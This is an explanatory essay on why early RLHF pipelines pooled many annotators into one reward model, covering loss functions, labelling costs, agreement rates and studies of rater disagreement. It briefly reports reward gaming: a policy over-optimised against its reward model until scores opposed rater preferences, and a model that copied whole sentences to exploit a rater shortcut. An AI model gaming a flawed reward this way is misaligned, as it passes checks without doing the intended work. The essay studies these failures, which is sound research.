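# Why RLHF pipelines collapsed annotators into a single reward signal

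## How many raters become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error against a reward function, a rule that someone writes beforehand to score each thing the system does. Such a rule is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for a good summary or a helpful answer. Most people can still tell which of two summaries they prefer, so RLHF collects these preferences and derives the reward function from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to work of 2011 on "preference-based" reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied it to language models from 2019, and Anthropic published its own version in 2022.

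The people who supply the preferences are mostly paid contractors. The papers call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and "rater" here covers them all. In OpenAI's figures, two raters judging the same pair of responses pick different winners roughly a quarter of the time. Yet the early pipelines at both companies pooled everybody's preferences, fitting a single reward function to them without using information about who had expressed which. Pooling involved several separate decisions, which may have been made for different reasons.

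### From comparison to trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text on web pages. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. These raters first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

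Next, a rater saw one prompt with four to nine responses from the model and ranked them. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, each recording which of two responses the rater ranked higher for that prompt. The team gathered rankings for about 33,000 training prompts and used them to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should be higher for responses that raters tend to choose.

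In the last step the raters are gone. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The full reward for a response y to a prompt x also contains a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

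Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) varied the penalty's strength in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. As a weaker penalty allowed more optimisation, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

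### Five papers, one design

InstructGPT was the fourth of five closely related papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, for which raters at Scale AI picked the best of four continuations or summaries. Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries of Reddit posts, asked raters to choose between two at a time, and released 64,832 comparisons. InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) widened the task from summaries to the prompts that OpenAI's customers typed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) built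 a chat assistant at Anthropic from separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The five papers have overlapping authors. Paul Christiano is an author of the first four, and Dario Amodei of all but InstructGPT. The methods are also linked. Ouyang and colleagues write that theirs follows the two summarisation papers, and Bai and colleagues follow the outline of the 2020 one. Pooling therefore looks more like one design that passed from project to project than a choice that five teams each weighed up.

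### The pairwise loss

To train a reward model, researchers adjust it until a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data, stops falling. For a single comparison the loss is

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, "preferred" is the response the rater chose, and "rejected" is the one the rater passed over. As before, r is the score the reward model gives a response to that prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

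σ of the score difference is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater will choose the preferred response. If the two responses have equal scores, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training pushes the scores towards the raters' choices, most strongly where the model was confidently wrong. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

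The formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. To allow for human error, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, which turns a predicted probability p into 0.9p + 0.05, so it can never reach 0 or 1. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one option is clearly better. They did not measure the 10%, and they applied it to every contractor, so it did not account for some raters being more careless than others.

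The loss does not include the rater's identity. Suppose one rater prefers response A to response B and another prefers B to A. The two comparisons contribute −log σ(d) and −log σ(−d), where d is the score of A minus the score of B, and their sum is smallest when d is zero. The data and the result would be the same if a single rater had judged the pair twice and changed her mind. In principle, a developer could distinguish these cases with a small change, by giving the reward model another input, r(x, y, rater), and storing a code for the rater with every comparison.

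Later methods changed the formula but still left out which rater made each judgement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the DPO loss as −log σ(βρ), where ρ is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability under the policy, relative to a reference model, minus the corresponding increase for the rejected response. Each training example is still a prompt, a winner and a loser. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) drops the assumption that each response has its own score and scores the pair as a whole. Its training objective accepts a probability in place of a single winner, so a 70–30 split among raters could enter as 0.7, but without recording which raters preferred which response. Neither the Bradley-Terry formula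 nor the separate reward model can therefore be the reason rater identity is left out.

### Where individual raters drop out

RLHF pipelines lose information about individual raters at three points: when the developer collects comparisons, when the reward model learns from them, and when the policy learns from the reward model.

Most comparisons are collected from only one rater, so the data can't show whether a second rater would have judged them differently. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five raters each to estimate agreement, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool for calibration. The single judgement was part of Anthropic's task, because a crowdworker held a conversation with the model and, at each turn, picked one of two possible replies to continue with.

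The loss used to fit the reward model does not include the rater's identity. InstructGPT came close to an exception in trying to prevent overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. They therefore processed all the pairs from one ranking together. Each ranking came from one rater, so this grouped that rater's judgements for one training step, but nothing linked them to the same rater's next ranking.

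During policy training, everything the reward model has learned is reduced to one number per response. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons under different instructions. The two criteria often conflict, and a reward model that learned mainly one did much worse than chance on the other. They trained on a mixture of the two datasets and gave the policy a single score. Since this step could merge even two criteria that the researchers had deliberately separated, differences between raters were unlikely to survive it.

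Each of these three losses could occur without the others. A reward model can include a rater index even when each comparison has only one label. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips for a task, and when Bai and colleagues vetted their crowdworkers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. With that many judgements from one person on similar material, a developer can estimate that person's preferences even if no two raters see the same pair. More labels per comparison would not by themselves distinguish the raters, because five labels on one comparison enter the loss function as five anonymous terms.

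A reward model that took the rater's identity as an input would produce one score per rater, and the developer would then have to decide how to turn those scores into a reward for the policy. The developer could average them, take the lowest, give more weight to the people a text affects, or train a separate policy for each group. When the data is pooled, the developer never faces that decision, and each rater's weight depends on how many comparisons they submitted. Bai and colleagues weighted every comparison equally, so a rater who submitted ten times as many comparisons as another contributed ten times as many terms to the loss.

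The three points may therefore have different explanations. Money and speed affect how many raters see a comparison, but they have little to do with why the reward model receives no information about the rater. More likely reasons for that are absent identifiers, habit, or a belief that differences between raters are mistakes. The obvious possible explanations for the single number are an algorithm that maximises one quantity and a company that wants to release one model.

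### Principled and incidental reasons

A reason for pooling raters is principled if it would still favour pooling when labels cost almost nothing and each one carries a rater identifier, a code showing which labels came from the same person. It is incidental if it would no longer apply once labels were cheap or developers kept the identifiers. A tight labelling budget seems incidental. The need to release one model is harder to classify. It would remain even with cheap labels and identifiers, but it only requires combining the scores at some point, which could happen after the reward model has kept the raters separate.

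The test can only be applied to stated reasons, and the five papers give them for some choices but not others. Two OpenAI teams explain why they bought one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues cite cost, and Stiennon and colleagues cite the number of labels they could get through. These reasons cover only the collection of comparisons, not pooling as a whole. Where the five papers describe their reward models, none gives a reason for leaving the rater out.

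In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues assume a single "human overseer" and define the agent's goal as producing behaviour that "the human" prefers, even though they used multiple contractors. Human labels on Atari games often did slightly worse than the same number of synthetic ones. The paper lists "inconsistency between different contractors labeling the same run" as a possible cause, and suggests that a better pipeline for outsourcing labels might address it. So they had noticed that raters differ, but they treated the differences as a quality control problem.

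The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes closest to stating a reason for pooling raters. In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues ask whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off those of different users. They call these questions obviously important but put them out of scope, because their subject is "aligning a single agent to a single user". They add that the method should work whatever the user's preferences are, provided there is enough feedback. This is a reason for not discussing aggregation, but it falls well short of an argument that pooling is the right way to aggregate.

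The agenda influenced the people who built the later systems. Jan Leike is an author of both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues take from the agenda their aim of training models to act in accordance with the user's intentions. The simplest explanation is that the loss has no variable for the rater because the first version had only one human, and nobody added one when that human became 40 contractors. This is an inference from the notation and the shared authorship, and none of the five papers gives it as the reason.

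## Cost and the choice of one label per comparison

The OpenAI teams knew the value of repeat labels and paid for some. Ziegler and colleagues had five raters label each query in a 5% sample. At that rate, 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 distinct queries. The team doubted that more repeats would help much, writing that averaging extra labels "does not resolve all the practical difficulties" of an ambiguous task. They thought it better to change the question, for instance by asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary.

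Where enough raters had judged the same comparison, Stiennon and colleagues took the choice that most of three raters made. It matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. They still usually collected only one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput".

Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons "for cost reasons", which they list among the limitations of InstructGPT. They say that labelling the same comparison more than once could have shown where contractors disagree and where one model is therefore unlikely to suit all of them. They also acknowledge that aligning to the average rater may be undesirable. For text that mostly affects a minority group, for example, a developer might want to give raters from that group more weight.

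Throughput and cost are nearly the same reason for collecting one label per comparison. The raters in the 2020 project earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, so judging old comparisons again took paid time away from new ones. The teams chose well if an hour of new comparisons improved the reward model more than an hour of repeat judgments would have.

### Why one label can be enough

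Suppose a share p of the raters would choose response A over response B, and the developer sends the pair to one rater picked at random. If the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability q, its expected loss on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected loss is smallest when q equals p. Sending the pair to three raters and adding up their losses triples the expected loss but doesn't change where the minimum is. So a developer who wants the average preference of the rater pool can aim for it with single labels. One label is a crude estimate of p, since it can only be 0 or 1, but the reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, and much of the error cancels out across them.

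A standard result from survey sampling shows why new pairs tend to beat repeats. Take a budget of B labels, spend it as m labels on each of B/m pairs, and use the labels to estimate some average, say how often raters prefer the shorter of two summaries. The variance of the estimate is

(m·s² + w²) / B

Here s² is the variance in preference from one pair to the next, and w² is the variance among raters who judge the same pair. With B fixed, raising m can only make the estimate worse. A reward model is more complicated than an average, but roughly the same logic applies.

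Both arguments depend on assigning pairs to raters at random. If one rater handled all the medical questions, the reward model would learn her view of medical answers as if it were everybody's, and a second rater on those questions would be well worth the money.

They also assume that the developer keeps every label rather than combining labels by majority vote. If 70% of raters prefer A, a majority of three random raters prefers A 78% of the time (3p² − 2p³), and a reward model trained on majority choices would learn 0.78. Voting reduces the minority's share, which single labels preserve on average. Using the most common of three labels brought the 2020 data closer to the researchers' judgement, but it would have given a biased estimate of what the raters preferred on average.

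### Sixty thousand labels, spent two ways

A team with money for 60,000 labels could judge 60,000 comparisons once or 20,000 comparisons three times. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons. Going from 20,000 to 60,000 is 1.58 doublings, so a team that labels each comparison three times loses roughly 1.7 points by covering fewer comparisons. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points in the same experiments, so the loss is about the same as from halving the model.

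The example assumes that a new comparison costs the same as a repeat. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which uses language models' predictions to support statistical regression, makes the same assumption in a simulation, where a budget of 1,250 human judgements covers either 1,250 observations judged once or 250 judged five times, and a new observation costs nothing extra. This seems about right for RLHF, because the language model can write new responses at very little cost and a second rater has to read the prompt from scratch, as the first did.

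The five points gained when the modal label raised agreement from 72% to 77% do not show that repeats easily outweigh the 1.7 points lost, because the two figures measure different things. The 1.7 points refer to how often a trained reward model predicts choices it has not seen, and the five points refer to how often the labels match the researchers' choices before any training. Cleaner labels would help the reward model by a smaller amount, because training on tens of thousands of single labels already averages away much of the error that a vote removes.

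The 1.7-point figure is probably too high. The team measured the effect of doubling on data that was mostly labelled once, and 20,000 comparisons with three labels each hold more information than 20,000 with one. The measurement is also less reliable when the held-out labels are noisy, because a better reward model is then marked wrong for disagreeing with a rater's mistake. A fair test would train one reward model on each version of the 60,000 labels and score both on the same carefully labelled comparisons.

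Stiennon and colleagues ran some experiments relevant to the trade-off between label quality and quantity. Leaving out raters with poor agreement rates did not help. Labels that raters had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model still did better with them than without them. These results favour volume, but the team had already turned away applicants who failed a test of speed and agreement, and it fired its weakest workers as it went along, so the raters it tried leaving out were the worst of a screened group.

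More labels did not always help, though. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. They could have spread the 20,000 labels over 5,000 comparisons, four each, without hurting the results. On Reddit summaries, raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, a result the team considered noisy. The team concluded that data quality was the limiting factor overall. The 2020 project responded by spending on more training and feedback for its raters rather than on repeat labels.

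*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar result at much larger scale, where adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set yielded almost no gain. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 carefully curated pairs, beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion.

Changing the training objective is another way to cope with noisy labels without collecting new ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated 40,000 labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry loss did better than an ordinary classifier only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The experiments varied label quality and quantity separately, so they do not show how many more labels would make up for a higher error rate.

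### More items or more raters

Other fields face the same trade-off, and some have measured it directly. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used three collections of dialogue in which several people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and predicted it from the others' labels on the same utterance. In IEMOCAP, one of the collections, the first label they revealed cut the prediction error (measured as log loss) by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. The other two collections showed a similar drop, so the first label on an utterance was worth roughly two and a half to three times as much as the second. Emotion labels differ from preferences between chatbot answers, but the task was to predict another label on the same item, which should favor repeated labels.

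An older experiment, *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), is closer to RLHF because it had people compare two text-generating models. Sending each item to one random worker took the least labelling effort to determine which model was better, though when the models were closer in quality, this method sometimes ran out of items before there was a result. That limits its use with a fixed test set, but hardly affects an RLHF team, which can generate as many new comparisons as it likes.

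*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) instead supports using many raters per item. It studies how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters so that a test of AI systems gives reliable results, and by that standard even three raters per item would be far too few. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety, the best number of raters per item under one error measure was 40 when the analysis did not track raters across items and 100 when it did. On a dataset of toxic comments, a similar change raised the best number from 9 to 20.

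These results are probably compatible, because they concern different goals. A researcher can estimate which response wins on average from a few labels per item, spread across many items, but measuring how opinion divides on each item takes many annotators per item, especially if each person's leanings carry over from one item to the next. The early RLHF teams fitted a reward model to capture the average preference, so one label per comparison was a sensible choice.

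With only one label per comparison, developers could not see which comparisons were contested, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues regretted. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) suggests what a second label would have shown. Two graduate students each judged the same 720 comparisons from Anthropic's published data, on a scale from −2 (the first response is much better) to +2 (the second is). In 13% of cases their scores were at least three points apart, which means they picked opposite winners and at least one of them rated their choice much better.

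The same students also rated the responses one at a time, from 1 to 5. About 10% of those ratings differed by three or more points, but the items disputed under the two methods overlapped by only about a quarter. A second label would thus have given OpenAI a list of contested comparisons, but the list would have depended a good deal on how the team phrased the question.

### One ranking, up to 36 pairs

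Both teams looked for ways to get more out of each rater's time. Raters spend much of that time reading the prompt, so Ziegler and colleagues offered four responses per query instead of two. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's raters rank responses "in order to speed up comparison collection", which yielded up to 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. After dropping ties, they had roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

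The pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Sorting nine responses takes at most 19 well-chosen comparisons, so nearly half of the 36 pairs follow from the others. A rater's dislike of long answers will also affect every pair where the lengths differ.

Ouyang and colleagues partly account for this by dividing the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. They also save computation by running the reward model once on each of the nine responses instead of processing 36 pairs separately. Ranking made each pair much cheaper to label, but still only one person judged a typical prompt.

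A full ranking may not even be the best use of a rater's time. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons in which the labeler picks the best of N candidates. Picking a winner is far easier than ranking the whole list, since a knockout among nine responses takes only eight comparisons. When human labels are scarce, it is often worth having people choose from a larger N. When labels are cheap because an AI model supplies them, the paper recommends a smaller N and more comparisons. Here too, the savings go into new comparisons rather than repeated labels of the same one.

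### What labels cost

Stiennon and colleagues don't give a price for their training data, but they report that it took "thousands of labeler hours" and a lot of the researchers' own time. Spread over the 64,832 comparisons they released, even 2,000 hours would come to nearly two minutes each. That is plausible, since raters wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the original post before comparing the two summaries. The team says the expense kept them from collecting an equally large set of human-written summaries to test against.

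The number of labels a team reports also understates what it paid for. Scale AI, which supplied the raters for the 2019 paper, mixed in test questions with known answers and threw away the work of people who failed them. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this checking could easily cost more than the labels in a short training run.

Later projects have published prices. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a median of $21 an hour and spent about $3,000 on 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives ranges of 10 to 70 cents and ten seconds to five minutes per comparison.

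At 30 cents per label, labelling 60,000 comparisons once costs $18,000. Labelling each one three times would add 120,000 labels and $36,000. OpenAI's raters worked more slowly than that price implies, so its bill would have been higher, perhaps two or three times as high.

That is not much for a company that had just trained GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that collecting the data and training InstructGPT cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3. "Cost reasons" is therefore unlikely to mean that OpenAI couldn't afford repeat labels. More likely, the team thought extra money would do more good elsewhere. Cost is a better excuse for universities. *Who and What?* (2026), which supports collecting many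 labels per item, acknowledges that doing so is a problem for research groups with little funding.

The time needed to collect labels may have mattered more than the money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, 120,000 extra labels would take 40 to 60 weeks. A team could hire more people, but each new rater needs training and supervision. Ouyang and colleagues kept their group to about 40 because a small group was easier to stay in close touch with.

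### What the money does not explain

All of these prices are for judgements. Recording who made each judgement takes none of the rater's time and almost none of the developer's. It also needs little storage, since a four-byte code on each of 60,000 labels takes up 240 kilobytes. The teams already had to track their raters, if only to pay them and to measure how often each one agreed with the researchers.

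Using the rater code in the reward model would have been harder. If 60,000 labels were divided evenly among 40 raters, each would have 1,500, which is little data for learning one person's taste from scratch, although a model could learn what the raters share from all the data and only the differences from each person's own labels. Someone would also have had to build and test the model. But these difficulties are matters of research effort, and neither team mentions them. The reasons they do give, price and throughput, explain why they collected one label per comparison but not why they left the rater code out of the reward model.

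The statistical case for labelling new comparisons instead of repeating old ones does not favour pooling annotators either. It would hold up fairly well if labels became cheap, since a new comparison usually provides more information than a repeat as long as labels cost anything. But if each label carries a code identifying its rater, labelling new comparisons works just as well for a reward model that keeps raters separate.

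*ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to train reward models on less data, used one label per comparison in its training set even though cost did not require it. It uses the MultiPref dataset, in which every comparison already has four labels from a pool of 227 annotators. The researchers drew one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". They kept track of who had given each label, and built smaller training sets by adding one annotator's comparisons at a time.

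## What an agreement rate near seventy percent shows

Because most comparisons had a single label, the early teams could measure disagreement only on small shared samples. They reported it as an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. For choices between two responses, the average rates ran from about 63% to 77%. Rates in that range can come from raters who want the same thing but make mistakes, or from raters who make no mistakes but want different things. A developer would want a different reward model in each case.

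### Who agreed with whom

Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts. Two of the paper's authors picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figures for raters are less certain because the paper gives two conflicting versions. In the main text, the authors agree with Scale AI's raters 38% of the time on the most cheerful continuation of a story and 46% of the time on the best Reddit summary. An appendix table lists those percentages as agreement between two raters, and lists agreement between an author and a rater as 44% and 38%, respectively. The table is probably right, since it includes margins of error and describes the sample (100 queries that five raters answered and two authors then labelled).

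The 2020 project asked for a choice between two summaries, which pushes all the percentages up. Stiennon and colleagues found that two raters agreed 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers had labelled more heavily, a rater and a researcher agreed 77% of the time and two researchers 73%. The 73% figure has a standard error of four points, so the gap is not evidence that researchers agreed with raters more than with one another. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the best raters on the easiest. The team excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which removes some of the closest calls.

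For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper calls these rates "quite high" for so complex a task. In the summarisation project, the researchers' agreement with each other varied by about 15 points with the difficulty of the pair, so a somewhat easier set of comparisons could account for the five-point gap here. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the unscreened raters had more uniform tastes.

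Anthropic's figure is the lowest. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found agreement of about 63%, even after excluding every comparison on which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference. They called this poor next to OpenAI's results, but suspected an unlucky sample because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With 320 examples, sampling error is about five points either way.

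### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree half the time on a two-way choice and a quarter of the time on a four-way choice. Cohen's kappa removes this advantage:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For 72.6% agreement on a choice between two options, it is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. The table applies the same formula to the other figures and uses the appendix version of the 2019 numbers.

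| Source | People compared | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| | Two raters, stories / summaries | 4 | 38% / 46% | 0.17 / 0.28 |
| | Author and rater, stories / summaries | 4 | 44% / 38% | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Rater and researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
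| | Two researchers after discussion | 2 | about 95% | 0.90 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

Correcting for chance changes two comparisons. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about as well in 2019 as in 2020, although the raw figures are 60% and 73%. Their raters did improve, from a kappa of 0.28 at best to 0.44, after the team put much more work into instructing them. After correction, Anthropic's 63% is on a par with agreement between authors and raters in OpenAI's 2019 project, whose authors blamed data quality for their mixed results. Comparing kappas across two-way and four-way choices is rough, though, because people choosing among four texts have more chances to be torn between two good ones.

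With two options, kappa can also be read as the share of comparisons on which two people would be certain to match if they tossed coins on all the others. For agreement of 72.6%, that share is 45.2%. Real raters could reach the same agreement rate in other ways.

### Error, taste and toss-ups

In a hypothetical "error group", all raters share one ranking of the responses, but each mistakenly picks the worse response 16.4% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.836² + 0.164² = 72.6% of the time.

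In a second group, the taste group, the raters make no mistakes. On every comparison, 83.6% of them prefer one response and 16.4% prefer the other, and each would give the same answer next week. The agreement rate is the same as in the first group because the arithmetic is the same.

In the toss-up group, raters split evenly on 54.8% of comparisons and are unanimous on the rest. Two raters match on all of the unanimous comparisons (45.2%) and half of the evenly split ones (27.4%), which again adds up to 72.6%.

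Other measurements would tell some of these groups apart.

| Measurement | Error | Taste | Toss-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Majority of three matches a fourth person | 79% | 79% | 72.6% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 72.6% | 100% | 72.6% or 100% |
| Best possible reward model, rater unknown | 83.6% | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| Best possible reward model, rater known | 83.6% | 100% | 72.6% or 100% |

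The toss-up group has two values in some rows because an even split can come from guessing or from two camps with settled, opposite views. The last two rows give the share of individual choices that a perfect model could predict. Pooling discards the rater's identity, which makes no difference to accuracy in the error group, because raters there differ only by chance, but lowers it by 16.4 points in the taste group.

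A majority vote can pick out the toss-up group. If a share p of raters prefers one response, taking the majority of three instead of a single label raises agreement with another rater by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)²

The gain from voting is zero when raters divide evenly or are unanimous, and it peaks at 6.25 points when about 85% of raters are on one side. In the 2020 data, voting raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, where an error group or a taste group would have reached 78%. The raters in that sample were therefore not a pure toss-up group. Voting produced most of the available gain, which suggests that many comparisons had a clear but not unanimous favourite. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 77%, so the exact mixture is unknown.

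The agreement rate is the highest accuracy a reward model could reach only in a toss-up group. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, which would be close to the best possible in a toss-up group but would leave 11 points to gain in either of the others. Anthropic's results are slight evidence against a pure toss-up group. On the sample of 320, the largest reward model matched the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, and in a pure toss-up group no model could predict a person's choices better than another person does.

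Random mistakes at the rate the 2017 paper assumed cannot explain the figures either. If people answer at random 10% of the time, they choose wrongly 5% of the time, and two of them still agree on about 90% of comparisons. They would disagree roughly a third as often as InstructGPT's raters did.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

Distinguishing error from taste requires asking the same person a question again or finding a pattern across one person's answers, such as always picking the shorter response. Neither a vote nor the agreement rate can do this, and none of the figures in the first table compares a rater's answers with each other.

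Ouyang and colleagues ran a crude test for lasting differences among InstructGPT's raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the raters left out, compared with 72.4% on the raters whose labels the models were trained on. If raters differed only in their random mistakes, a new group should be as easy to predict as an old one, so the 2.8-point drop hints at lasting differences. But it is weak evidence either way. The groups may have judged different kinds of prompts, which would exaggerate the drop. If all 40 raters took part, each group had about eight people, and opposite tastes within a group would have largely cancelled out. Ouyang and colleagues took the small drop as a sign that their models generalise to other raters, which it is, at least for raters from the same vendors.

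The researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion, but it is unclear why. Discussion may have revealed that one of them had misread something. It may equally have led two people with different priorities to adopt a common rule for the occasion, and the researchers were colleagues who had defined the task together.

Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake, which none of the three imaginary groups accounts for. On Reddit summaries in 2019, two raters agreed with each other more often than a rater agreed with one of the researchers (46% against 38%, if the appendix is right). Ziegler and colleagues think this was because raters took a shortcut. Raters were supposed to penalise inaccuracy, and a summary that copies whole sentences from the post is usually accurate, so they could work faster by mainly checking for copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the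 time, and the raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters evaluated. More agreement among those raters would have made the data look better without improving it.

### What raters disagree about

Someone who reads the disputed comparisons can at least guess at the cause. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for two datasets that kept every individual label. MultiPref, the four-label dataset behind *ResponseRank*, has about 10,000 comparisons. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses that three to five raters scored from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's two scores served as that rater's preference. A comparison counted as diverging when raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were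 slight or ties. Raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. There were strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

The paper identifies ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging examples in each dataset, and an example could have more than one cause. Length was the most common, a factor in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one example, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was better for a question about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements were over two different ways of refusing a request, which did not occur in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts that some raters miss or forgive, were a factor in 14% and 24%.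 The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the method allows. Three of the authors coded 50 new examples from each dataset to check the list, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.59. More importantly, they inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. Chatbot answers often differ in length even when all raters agree on which is better, so a difference in length is only weak evidence that length caused a dispute. Even if it did, one rater whose preference changes from day to day can produce the same labels as two raters with stable, opposite preferences.

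The second half of the study examines how reward models score contested comparisons. The researchers turned Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, into several reward models, training some on the majority's choice and others on every individual label. They tested each on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. On MultiPref, when raters agreed, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79. The same model trained on individual labels gave 0.67, a lower confidence that is expected from the loss function.

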